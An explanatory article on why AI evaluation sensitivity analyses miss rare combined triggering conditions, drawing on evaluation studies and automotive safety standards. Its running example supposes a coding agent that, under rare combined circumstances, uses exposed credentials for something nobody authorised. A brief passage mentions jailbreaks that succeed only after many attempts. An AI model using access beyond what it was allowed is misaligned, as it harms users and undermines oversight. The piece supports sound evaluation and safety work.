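# Rare Triggering Conditions in Sensitivity Analyses of AI Evaluations

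## What are sensitivity analyses and rare triggering conditions?

An AI evaluation tests how an AI model behaves and reports a result, such as that a coding agent completes 92% of its tasks or that a chatbot answers unsafely in 6% of conversations. The result depends on both the model and the evaluators' choices, such as the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and the method of marking. In a sensitivity analysis, evaluators vary those choices and measure how much the result changes. If it barely changes, they have some reason to trust it. It is less clear how much they should trust it if the model fails badly only under rare conditions, because they can vary every ordinary choice without ever producing those conditions.

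Most of the vocabulary comes from two older fields, the statistics of computer simulation and the safety engineering of road vehicles. Terms from both need some adapting to fit language models.

### From test item to reported score

Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding agent fails. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web search.) The evaluators collect a few hundred programming tasks as test items and put each one into a prompt with instructions. They choose sampling settings, mainly the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. They connect the tools and build an environment for the agent to work in, usually a sandbox, which is a computer sealed off from anything the agent could damage. The agent then attempts the tasks, and a judge, which can be a script, a person or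 a second language model, marks each run as a success or a failure. A formula, often an average, combines the marks into the reported score. The evaluation pipeline is everything involved in turning a model into a reported score, from the test items to the formula.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, models the score of a single run as a sum, which in simplified form is:

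$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m + \text{pairwise interactions} + \text{noise}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, and the next four terms are the amounts by which item i, prompt variant v, temperature h and model m (the judge or the model under test) raise or lower the score. The interactions cover joint effects, such as a judge being harsh only on certain items. For agents, Messing counts the whole harness (the system prompt, the tools and the loop that runs the agent) as part of the prompt variant. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, lists agent reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration as further choices for agents. If a tool times out in one run but not the next, Messing's formula has no separate term for the timeout, so its effect becomes part of the noise.

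### Sensitivity, uncertainty and coverage

An uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a result is, and a sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) criticises modellers for often confusing the two. Economists often call an uncertainty analysis a sensitivity analysis. For an AI evaluation, the uncertainty analysis gives the range in which the result may lie, given everything uncertain in the pipeline, and the sensitivity analysis divides that uncertainty among the parts of the pipeline.

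Messing's study includes both a sensitivity analysis and an uncertainty analysis. The sensitivity analysis used 141 pairs of prompt and response from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, disagreement between judges over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In the uncertainty analysis, the usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of judge and prompt, were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in the applications to safety and political ideology.

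A percentage like that 43.8% is a variance share, the fraction of all variation in a result that analysts attribute to one factor. Saltelli and colleagues give a common formula for the share of a factor x in a result y:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{V_x\big(E(y \mid x)\big)}{V(y)}$$

To compute the share of the variance in y that x explains, an analyst fixes x at one value and averages y over everything else. The analyst does the same for the other values of x, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the total variance of y. A share of 1 means that x alone determines y. Both variances weight each value of x by its probability.

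A perturbation is one deliberate change to an input, a setting or the environment, such as rewording the prompt, swapping the judge or making a tool time out. The simplest design applies one perturbation at a time and keeps everything else at its normal value. Saltelli and colleagues object that this design covers little of the space of possible combinations. If each combination of three factors is a point in a cube, changing one factor at a time from the centre can reach the cube's faces but never its corners. With ten factors, the ball that contains all the points this design can reach fills 0.25% of the space.

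Global methods vary the factors together, so they can reach the corners of the input space. However, the analyst generally has to specify a probability distribution over the inputs, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains. For a rare condition, someone therefore has to know that the condition exists and estimate how often it occurs.

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions that a test has exercised. One can count the conditions or weight them by how often they occur, and the two versions can differ a good deal. (Statisticians, Messing among them, also use "coverage" for how often a confidence interval contains the true value, which is a different thing.)

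### Triggering conditions

The term "triggering condition" comes from ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken (ISO, 2022). In one of its examples, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The perception software is not accurate enough, and something about that stretch of road exposed the weakness. ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The full definition also covers reactions that leave the system unable to prevent or catch certain kinds of misuse. A condition is only a "potential" triggering condition until engineers have established that it can set off such a reaction.

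The trigger is separate from the weakness it exposes. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a driving system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. This weakness does no harm on a straight road. The trigger is a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, which the system hits because it brakes too late. Often the trigger is a combination of conditions, and ISO allows for several that build up gradually. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes an object that the sensors miss. The trigger there includes both the object and the bad weather or odd appearance that helped hide it.

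*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ISO definition is circular, because it relies on "hazardous behaviour", a term that the standard leaves undefined and explains only through triggering conditions. The paper instead starts from harm and builds the other terms on it. AI evaluators can similarly fix what counts as a failure before they look for causes. A triggering condition is then a circumstance, or combination of circumstances, under which a failure becomes much more likely. This definition replaces ISO's "initiator" with "more likely" because a language model can succeed and fail on the same input. The paper also proposes defining the "occurrence" of a triggering condition as the probability of encountering it during operation. The counterpart for AI evaluations is the trigger rate, written ε,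 which is the share of real use in which the triggering condition is present.

### Rare inputs, rare outputs and episodic conditions

Sometimes the input is rare. ISO mentions an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it properly. Such a failure may be nearly certain once the input appears, and the tester's problem is to think of the input or come across it.

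A rare output can also follow an ordinary input. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so a single prompt has a huge number of possible completions, and a few of them are very strange. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model trained on simple children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They kept the prompt fixed and let only the completion vary, whereas earlier work by Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and estimated the probability of a single rare token (a word or piece of a word). A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the behaviour of interest. If that probability is one in a million for an ordinary query, the tester has no unusual input to look for, and finding the behaviour requires either a great many samples or a more efficient sampling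 method.

An episodic condition lasts for a stretch of time or a whole session, so neighbouring runs share it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn of that session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting, and engineers took over a week to find the cause of this one.

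Two unrelated experiments had helped to mask the bug, so the rarity of stale sessions probably doesn't fully explain why it was missed. Still, a test that opens a fresh session for every item never includes an idle hour, no matter how many items it has. Ten runs in one session are also much weaker evidence than ten runs in separate sessions, because the condition is present in either all of them or none.

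### A running example

This example uses a fictitious agent and round numbers. In an ordinary run (one task from start to finish), the agent fails 1% of the time, and each failure does 1 unit of harm. Three circumstances can complicate a run: a tool times out, the session is very long, or login credentials are in the working folder. One or two of these make no difference, but when all three occur together, the agent fails in 80% of runs, and each failure does 1,000 units of harm. For example, late in a long session, with its usual tool unavailable, the agent might use the credentials for something nobody authorised.

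Each circumstance holds in 5% of runs, independently of the other two, so the trigger rate is

$$\varepsilon = 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.000125 = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

A million runs then look like this:

| Per million runs | Ordinary runs | Triggered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 999,875 | 125 |
| Failures | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Total cost in units | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |

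Independence is a strong assumption. A long session involves more tool calls and so more chances of a timeout, which would raise ε. If the three circumstances always occurred together, ε would be 5%, or 400 times its value under independence.

The example also shows that coverage can make a test look more thorough than it is. Three circumstances, each present or absent, make eight combinations. Changing one circumstance at a time from a normal run reaches four of them. A more thorough test that included every combination except the one with all three present would have 87.5% coverage by count and 99.9875% by frequency, but it would still contain no severe failures.

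### Scale and averages

A test of 1,000 runs contains on average 0.125 triggered runs, so it most likely contains none. Tests of about that size are common. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a post about predicting such failures from small samples, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries every day. Its example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, that fails in thousands of attempts during the evaluation but works after a million attempts in real use. Dorman and colleagues likewise argue that outputs too unlikely to show up in testing will occur with some regularity after release. The fictitious agent's ε stays at 1 in 8,000 at any scale, but over a billion runs the agent would fail severely about 100,000 times.

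The triggered runs barely change the average failure rate, which rises from 1.00% to 1.01%. A test of 1,000 runs cannot detect that difference, because the 95% interval around a rate of 1% extends from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. A buyer could still use the test to choose between this agent and a rival that fails 5% of the time. But the test is close to useless for estimating the expected cost. If it includes no triggered run, the estimate is about 0.01 units per run, while the true figure is about 0.11. About 91% of the true cost comes from triggered runs, which make up one run in 8,000.

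Average performance and the probability of a rare failure are therefore different quantities, and a test can be well designed to estimate one while providing almost no information about the other. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* makes this point about vessels, drones and robots, whose failures tend to come from unusual combinations of conditions, while standard testing mostly covers uneventful cases. For language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmark tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, treats accuracy on a benchmark and generalised accuracy as separate quantities, as Messing notes. But both are averages, and the agent in the example could do well on either.

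## Which conditions do current sensitivity analyses vary?

The fictitious agent's severe failures happen only when a tool timeout, a long session and exposed credentials occur in the same run. An analysis can connect failures to a condition only if the condition varied during the test and someone recorded it. Recent analyses have mostly varied the judge, the wording of the prompt, the test items, the harness, and the time and memory available to the agent. These choices strongly affect ordinary scores, and several studies show that the usual error bars are too narrow. Almost none of the studies set up a condition known to be rare in use.

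### Judges, prompts and items

Messing calls the framework behind the simplified model in the previous section "total evaluation error". In the full version, the pairwise interactions are

$$(\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\phi\lambda)_{vm} + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + (\phi\tau)_{vh} + (\alpha\tau)_{ih}$$

The first term, for example, is the interaction between item i and judge m. The noise consists of e, which contains more complicated interactions, and ρ, the variation that remains between repetitions at identical settings. Items and prompt variants count as random draws because evaluators want to generalise to others they might have used, while judges and temperatures count as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately.

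To estimate the variances, evaluators run a crossed design, in which every judge scores every item several times under every combination of prompt variant and temperature. If changing the judge shifts all the scores, the variance is attributed to the judge, and if it shifts only the scores of certain items, the variance is attributed to the interaction between item and judge. Evaluators fit the model by restricted maximum likelihood, choosing the variances that make the data most probable after allowing for the estimation of the fixed effects from the same data.

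Evaluators can then project the precision of a test they have not yet run. With N items, V prompt variants, M judges and R repetitions, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_\phi}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_\lambda}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\lambda}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\phi\lambda}}{VM} + \dots + \frac{\sigma^2_\rho}{NVMR}$$

Adding items shrinks only the variance terms that are divided by N, the number of items. In the AILuminate data, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance and the interaction between prompt and judge contributed another 12.4%. Neither term is divided by N, so even with unlimited similar items, at least 56% of the variance would remain and the standard error would fall by no more than 25%.

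This makes the analysis a good guide to where more testing is worthwhile. Messing projects that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

The framework also corrects error bars. Messing computed ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and a single prompt, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, those intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Intervals from smaller samples contained it more often, because extra matches narrow the interval around the result for one judge and prompt without bringing that result closer to the average.

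Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The published intervals include only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. After Messing added variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

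All these results depend on which conditions the analyst includes. The 141 AILuminate items came from 36 prompts put to four models, and 94% of the responses were safe, so most of the variance came from the remaining, borderline responses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance. Messing had dropped a fifth prompt variant, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off responses. If the analysis had included those responses and counted them as wrong, prompt wording would have explained 70%. Messing had a good reason to drop the variant, because the framework requires all variants to measure the same thing. But users may also forget that instruction, and 70% might be the more relevant number for an evaluator interested in those users.

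Messing states that the framework cannot show whether the items cover what they should. For example, a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech would give a precise but incomplete estimate.

### Questions beyond the benchmark

Evaluators usually want to know how a model performs beyond the questions in a benchmark, which are only a sample. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the answers with generalised linear mixed models, which resemble Messing's model but suit answers that are either right or wrong.

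The error bars depend on whether the target is benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual formula (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalised accuracy, though not the most precise. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer who expects to ask new questions has less reason to prefer one model over the other.

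Keller and colleagues also separate variance between questions from variance within each question, which can reveal inconsistency even when averages are equal. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions. This distinction is helpful for rare failures because a question that a model gets wrong one time in ten is a different problem from one it always gets wrong.

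Generalised accuracy still extends only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. If all the benchmark's programming tasks start in a fresh sandbox without credentials, the hypothetical similar tasks do too.

The UK AI Security Institute's framework addresses tests with little data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, treat evaluation results as nested: repetitions belong to items, items to subdomains, and subdomains to domains such as coding or reasoning. The probability p of success in a run depends on recorded features of the run, X₁ to X_k:

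$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k$$

The nested version uses partial pooling, which means that data from one group also informs the estimates for others. A low score on one reasoning benchmark, for example, somewhat lowers the estimate for another. This keeps the estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas the usual rule of thumb for a t-test is at least 20 to 30 per group. Needing less data matters because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The Bayesian method also returns a distribution of plausible values instead of a single number, so if the safety threshold is 25%, an evaluator doesn't have to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous.

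An evaluator could apply this framework to the fictitious agent by recording the three circumstances as features and adding the product of all three. Messing's model stops at two-way interactions, so without that product most of the trigger's effect would end up in e. But the evaluator would first have to suspect that these circumstances matter. Partial pooling might also understate the trigger's effect, because when a few triggered runs share a group with many ordinary ones, it can pull their estimated failure rate down towards that of the rest.

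### Rewritten prompts

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording and formatting of prompts from eight benchmarks while trying to keep their meaning. The researchers introduced typos, split and merged words, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added personas or emotional phrases, and had a language model paraphrase the questions. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered question still contained everything needed to answer it.

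Average performance fell by up to about 21%. A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Pairs of perturbations had larger effects. On MMLU, one small model's accuracy dropped by as much as 45%, and the order of the two changes affected the results.

For most of the open-weight models, perturbations accounted for roughly half of the variance in whether answers were correct. Romanou and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of rewording from random variation in the model's output.

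On MMLU, Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompts, while Romanou and colleagues attribute over half to perturbations, but these are shares of different variances. Messing divides up the variance of an *average* score, in which a question that flips from right to wrong can cancel one that flips the other way. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of individual answers, where flips don't cancel. They also damage the text more severely than Messing does, and they test other models. Readers need to know which variance a "prompt sensitivity" percentage refers to.

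*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) also found unstable details behind stable averages. It studied sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features. One language model writes a description of each feature and another scores the description. Mean scores stayed fairly stable across most conditions. But when the researchers drew a new random set of example texts, the ten best features under three of the four scoring methods overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less.

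### Tasks and curves

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined its own headline measure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. METR fits it with a curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

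Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The data come from about 230 tasks in around 80 families. METR tried other curves, removed the public tasks, and estimated how errors in the task lengths might affect the results.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
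| Shape of the curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | usually small, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, with 0 to 60% possible |

METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choices in the analysis. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, supports this, because it came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides no data to constrain the far end of the curve.

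One of METR's checks bears directly on rare failures. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The curve puts the success rate on such tasks near 100%, so a few failures flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, to allow for some failures even on trivial tasks. That is sensible for estimating the horizon, but it models the failures as a constant background rate. Someone interested in triggering conditions would want to examine those runs to find out what they had in common.

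### Time, memory and repeated runs

A coding agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly its recommended resources and killed the task's container (its isolated environment) as soon as it exceeded them. The most generous setting had no cap.

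Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With resources above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the success rate rose by almost 4, as the extra memory let the agent use more memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points in total between the strictest and most generous settings. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

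*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports gains of about the same size.

In that 2026 analysis, removing the memory and time limits added about 5 to 10 points, mostly from a handful of tasks that kept timing out under the limits. This is plausible, because if five of the 89 tasks went from never succeeding to always succeeding, the score would rise by 5.6 points. An average gain of a few points can therefore come from a very large effect on a few tasks and almost no effect on the others.

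In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the time limit to up to 32 times its normal length. At the normal limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with the Terminus-2 harness. Most of that gap closed with the longer limit, which suggests that Terminus-2 mainly needed more time. More than half of all failed trials at the normal limit had ended in a timeout.

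They also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 12 of these, a software package, website or other external dependency had changed since the benchmark's release. Repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points, though the overall ranking stayed much the same. Such changes are hard to catch with a sensitivity analysis run in a single week, because the external dependencies are the same in every run.

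Harnesses with similar pass rates can still differ a lot in other ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. An analysis of pass rates alone would have missed most of that difference, and it would also miss differences in how much harm failures cause.

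Scores vary even when evaluators change nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, using three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. The score for the same setup changed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked for each task, and they recommend several independent runs per task. If the fictitious agent's three circumstances occurred at their usual rates, 60,000 runs would include about 7.5 triggered runs and 6 severe failures, too few to change the pass rate noticeably.

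Only one of these studies mentions an episodic condition. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day but did not measure the effect. The fluctuation probably occurred because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. Anthropic suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days to average out the noise, which improves the estimate of the average score. To find out whether heavy traffic triggers a particular failure, evaluators would also have to record the traffic and compare runs under heavy and light traffic.

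Benchmark maintainers have started to remove this kind of noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting resources and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. But timeouts and resource shortages also happen in real use. If tools never timed out in the test environment, the fictitious agent's trigger rate would be zero during the test, whatever it is after release.

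### How rare were the conditions?

The table lists what each study varied and whether that included a condition known to occur in fewer than 1 in 100 real uses.

| Study | What varied | Range | Condition rarer than 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing (AILuminate) | items, prompts, judges, repetitions | 141 items, 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 repetitions | No |
| Keller and colleagues | models, questions | 22 models, 3 benchmarks | No |
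| Luettgau and colleagues | any recorded feature of a run | works with under 20 data points per evaluation | Only if evaluators add one |
| Romanou and colleagues | surface form of prompts | single perturbations and pairs, 8 benchmarks | Unclear, as rates in real use are not established |
| METR | curves, task set, task lengths | about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours | No, though one curve assumes failures in 1 of 200 trivial runs |
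| Anthropic | computing resources | recommended amount to no cap | No, though infrastructure errors fell to 1 in 200 |
| Buchanan and colleagues | time limit, harness, task repairs | up to 32 times the normal time | No |
| Vats and Golev | harness | 3 harnesses, 50 tasks | No |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | repetitions, models, harnesses, temperature | 60,000 runs | None set on purpose |

Evaluators choose most of these settings for every run, including the judge and the memory limit. Studying them first makes sense because they affect every score. The pairs of perturbations in *Brittlebench* come closest to a trigger that combines several circumstances, but nobody knows how often users produce those pairs.

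Messing recommends a small pilot study across the factors that vary in deployment, followed by more testing where the pilot finds the most variance. This is good advice for ordinary sources of error. But for the fictitious agent, a pilot of 141 runs drawn from real use would have a 1.7% chance of including a triggered run, so the remaining testing would almost certainly go to other factors.

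## Why can a rare trigger go undetected in a sensitivity analysis?

The 141-run pilot would probably miss the fictitious agent's trigger because it would contain no triggered run. A much larger test could also miss it, for three other reasons. The trigger accounts for very little of the variance in ordinary scores. A design that changes one factor at a time never combines the three circumstances. The usual statistical models describe typical variation and do not account for a rare condition under which the agent behaves quite differently. Each of these four problems has a separate remedy that does not fix the others.

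### No triggered runs in the sample

If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them include no triggered run is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

For the fictitious agent, with ε = 1/8,000, this gives:

| Number of runs | Probability of no triggered run |
|---|---|
| 141 | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 88.2% |
| 8,000 | 36.8% |
| 24,000 | 5.0% |

An evaluator therefore needs about 24,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. The agent still succeeds in a fifth of triggered runs, so the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a severe failure. If several runs share a session, the chance of a miss is higher for the same number of runs.

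A test of 1,000 runs can cover each of the three circumstances and still miss their combination. On average, it includes 50 runs with a tool timeout, 50 long sessions and 50 runs with exposed credentials, but only 2.5 runs with any given pair of these circumstances and 0.125 with all three. The analyst sees each circumstance vary, finds no sign that any of them raises the failure rate, and reasonably concludes that none of them matters.

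Reanalysing the same data doesn't help detect a trigger that never occurred in it. Many analysts estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and checks how much the result changes. If the original sample has no triggered run, none of the new samples will have one either. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, lists among the bootstrap's failures that it misses any rare events the original sample missed and cannot produce values more extreme than those observed.

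Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they estimate how much human influence has changed the odds of extreme weather. They count how often an event occurs in simulations with and without that influence. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) points out that if the event never occurs in one set of simulations, every bootstrap sample from that set also has a rate of zero, so the samples have no variation to estimate the uncertainty from. The paper compared ten interval methods on 5,000 synthetic datasets for each of 100 scenarios, and the bootstrap methods performed poorly.

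If 1,000 runs of the fictitious agent produce ten ordinary failures and no severe one, the bootstrap's 95% interval for the expected cost extends from roughly 0.004 to 0.017 units per run. The true figure is 0.11, more than six times the upper end. About 90% of tests of this size contain no severe failure, so the "95%" interval contains the true cost only about 10% of the time. No test of 1,000 runs can give an estimate close to 0.11, because the estimate is far too low without a severe failure and rises to about 1.01, nine times too high, with just one.

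Statisticians have recently warned about using the bootstrap in AI evaluations because of a milder version of this problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it for tests with fewer than 100 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations and found that both bootstrap and normal-theory intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should. With 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, that interval has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

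One fix is to add one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling, which widens the interval for the overall failure rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favors this over other bootstrap methods. But an artificial failure has no session length or credentials, so it provides no information about the trigger. The analyst would also have to decide whether to count it as 1 unit of harm or 1,000.

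### A small share of the variance

Even if the test is large enough to contain triggered runs in their natural proportion, a standard sensitivity analysis would rank the trigger low.

Let Y be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let T be 1 if the run is triggered and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

$$V(Y) = V\big(E[Y \mid T]\big) + E\big(V[Y \mid T]\big)$$

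The total variance V(Y) is the variance between triggered and ordinary runs plus the average variance within each group. The trigger's variance share is the between-group variance divided by V(Y).

The expected value of Y is 0.01 in an ordinary run and 0.80 in a triggered one. If Δ is the difference, 0.79, then E[Y | T] = 0.01 + ΔT. The variance of T is ε(1 − ε), as for any variable that is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, and multiplying T by Δ multiplies its variance by Δ². So

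$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\Delta^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{V(Y)} = \frac{0.79^2 \times 0.000125 \times 0.999875}{0.0100} \approx 0.0078$$

The trigger explains about 0.8% of the variance in failures, even though triggered failures make up about 91% of the expected cost.

A low ranking can also lead evaluators to stop varying a factor. Saltelli and colleagues describe "factor fixing", in which analysts find the factors that contribute very little to the uncertainty so that they can hold them constant from then on. If the evaluators therefore kept credentials out of the working folder in all later tests, the trigger could never occur in those tests.

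The trigger's share of the variance is low mostly because ordinary failures are much more common. Even if the agent failed in every triggered run, the share would rise only to 1.2%. If the agent never failed in ordinary runs, the share would be 80%, even though the trigger would be just as rare. A variance share therefore depends on the amount of other variation, and a trigger is easiest to overlook in a system with many minor failures.

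Weighting the outcomes by cost corrects this. Let C be the cost of a run, with 1 unit for an ordinary failure and 1,000 for a triggered one. The expected cost is 0.01 in an ordinary run and 800 in a triggered run, and the variance of C is almost exactly 100. The trigger's share becomes

$$\frac{(800 - 0.01)^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{V(C)} \approx \frac{80}{100} = 0.8$$

The other 20% comes almost entirely from chance within triggered runs, since the agent fails in some of them and succeeds in others.

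The evaluators need at least a rough idea of how much harm each kind of failure does. If a triggered failure did 10 units of harm instead of 1,000, the trigger's variance share would be 40%, but triggered failures would make up only 9% of the expected harm. Variance depends on squared differences, so it can overstate or understate the importance of a rare factor that does a lot of harm. Weighting also doesn't solve the sampling problem. In 88% of tests with 1,000 runs, T is 0 in every run, so the trigger's computed effect is zero whatever the weights.

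### One change at a time

A one-at-a-time design for the fictitious agent would consist of normal runs, runs with a tool timeout, runs in long sessions and runs with exposed credentials. The failure rate is 1% in all four settings. A million runs per setting would estimate this rate more precisely but still contain no triggered run.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, introduced the geometric argument from the first section, in which every point that the design can reach lies in a ball inside the cube of all combinations. If each of d factors has a range of length 1, changing one factor moves the test at most ½ away from the centre, so the ball has a radius of ½. Its volume, as a fraction of the cube's, is

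$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula gives 52% for three factors, 16% for five and 0.25% for ten. Meanwhile the corners, where every factor takes an extreme value, get further away. Their distance from the centre is √d/2, which for ten factors is more than three times the radius of the ball.

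Even 0.25% overstates the design's coverage, because the tested points lie only on a cross of d straight lines through the ball. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the figure a "very generous upper bound". When each of ten factors is either present or absent, changing one at a time reaches 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

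The geometric argument is about volume, but users aren't spread evenly over the cube. In 99.3% of real runs, the fictitious agent faces at most one of its three circumstances, so the one-at-a-time design covers almost everything users do. The argument shows that most combinations go untested, but whether those combinations matter depends on how the factors interact and how serious the failures are. If the effects of the factors add up, changing one at a time is enough, and Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models proven to be linear.

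They also explain why modellers keep using the design. If only one factor changed, it must have caused any change in the result. Modellers also trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it. Moving more factors together makes the model more likely to crash or misbehave, which is also why varying all the factors usually uncovers errors in the model. For an agent evaluation, such a crash may be the most useful result, because evaluators should be looking for combinations that break the agent.

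Designs that vary the factors together can reach the corners, and Sobol indices summarise the results. The first-order index is the variance share η² from the first section. It measures what a factor explains by itself, averaged over all the others. The total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves the factor:

$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{V\big(E[Y \mid X_{-i}]\big)}{V(Y)}$$

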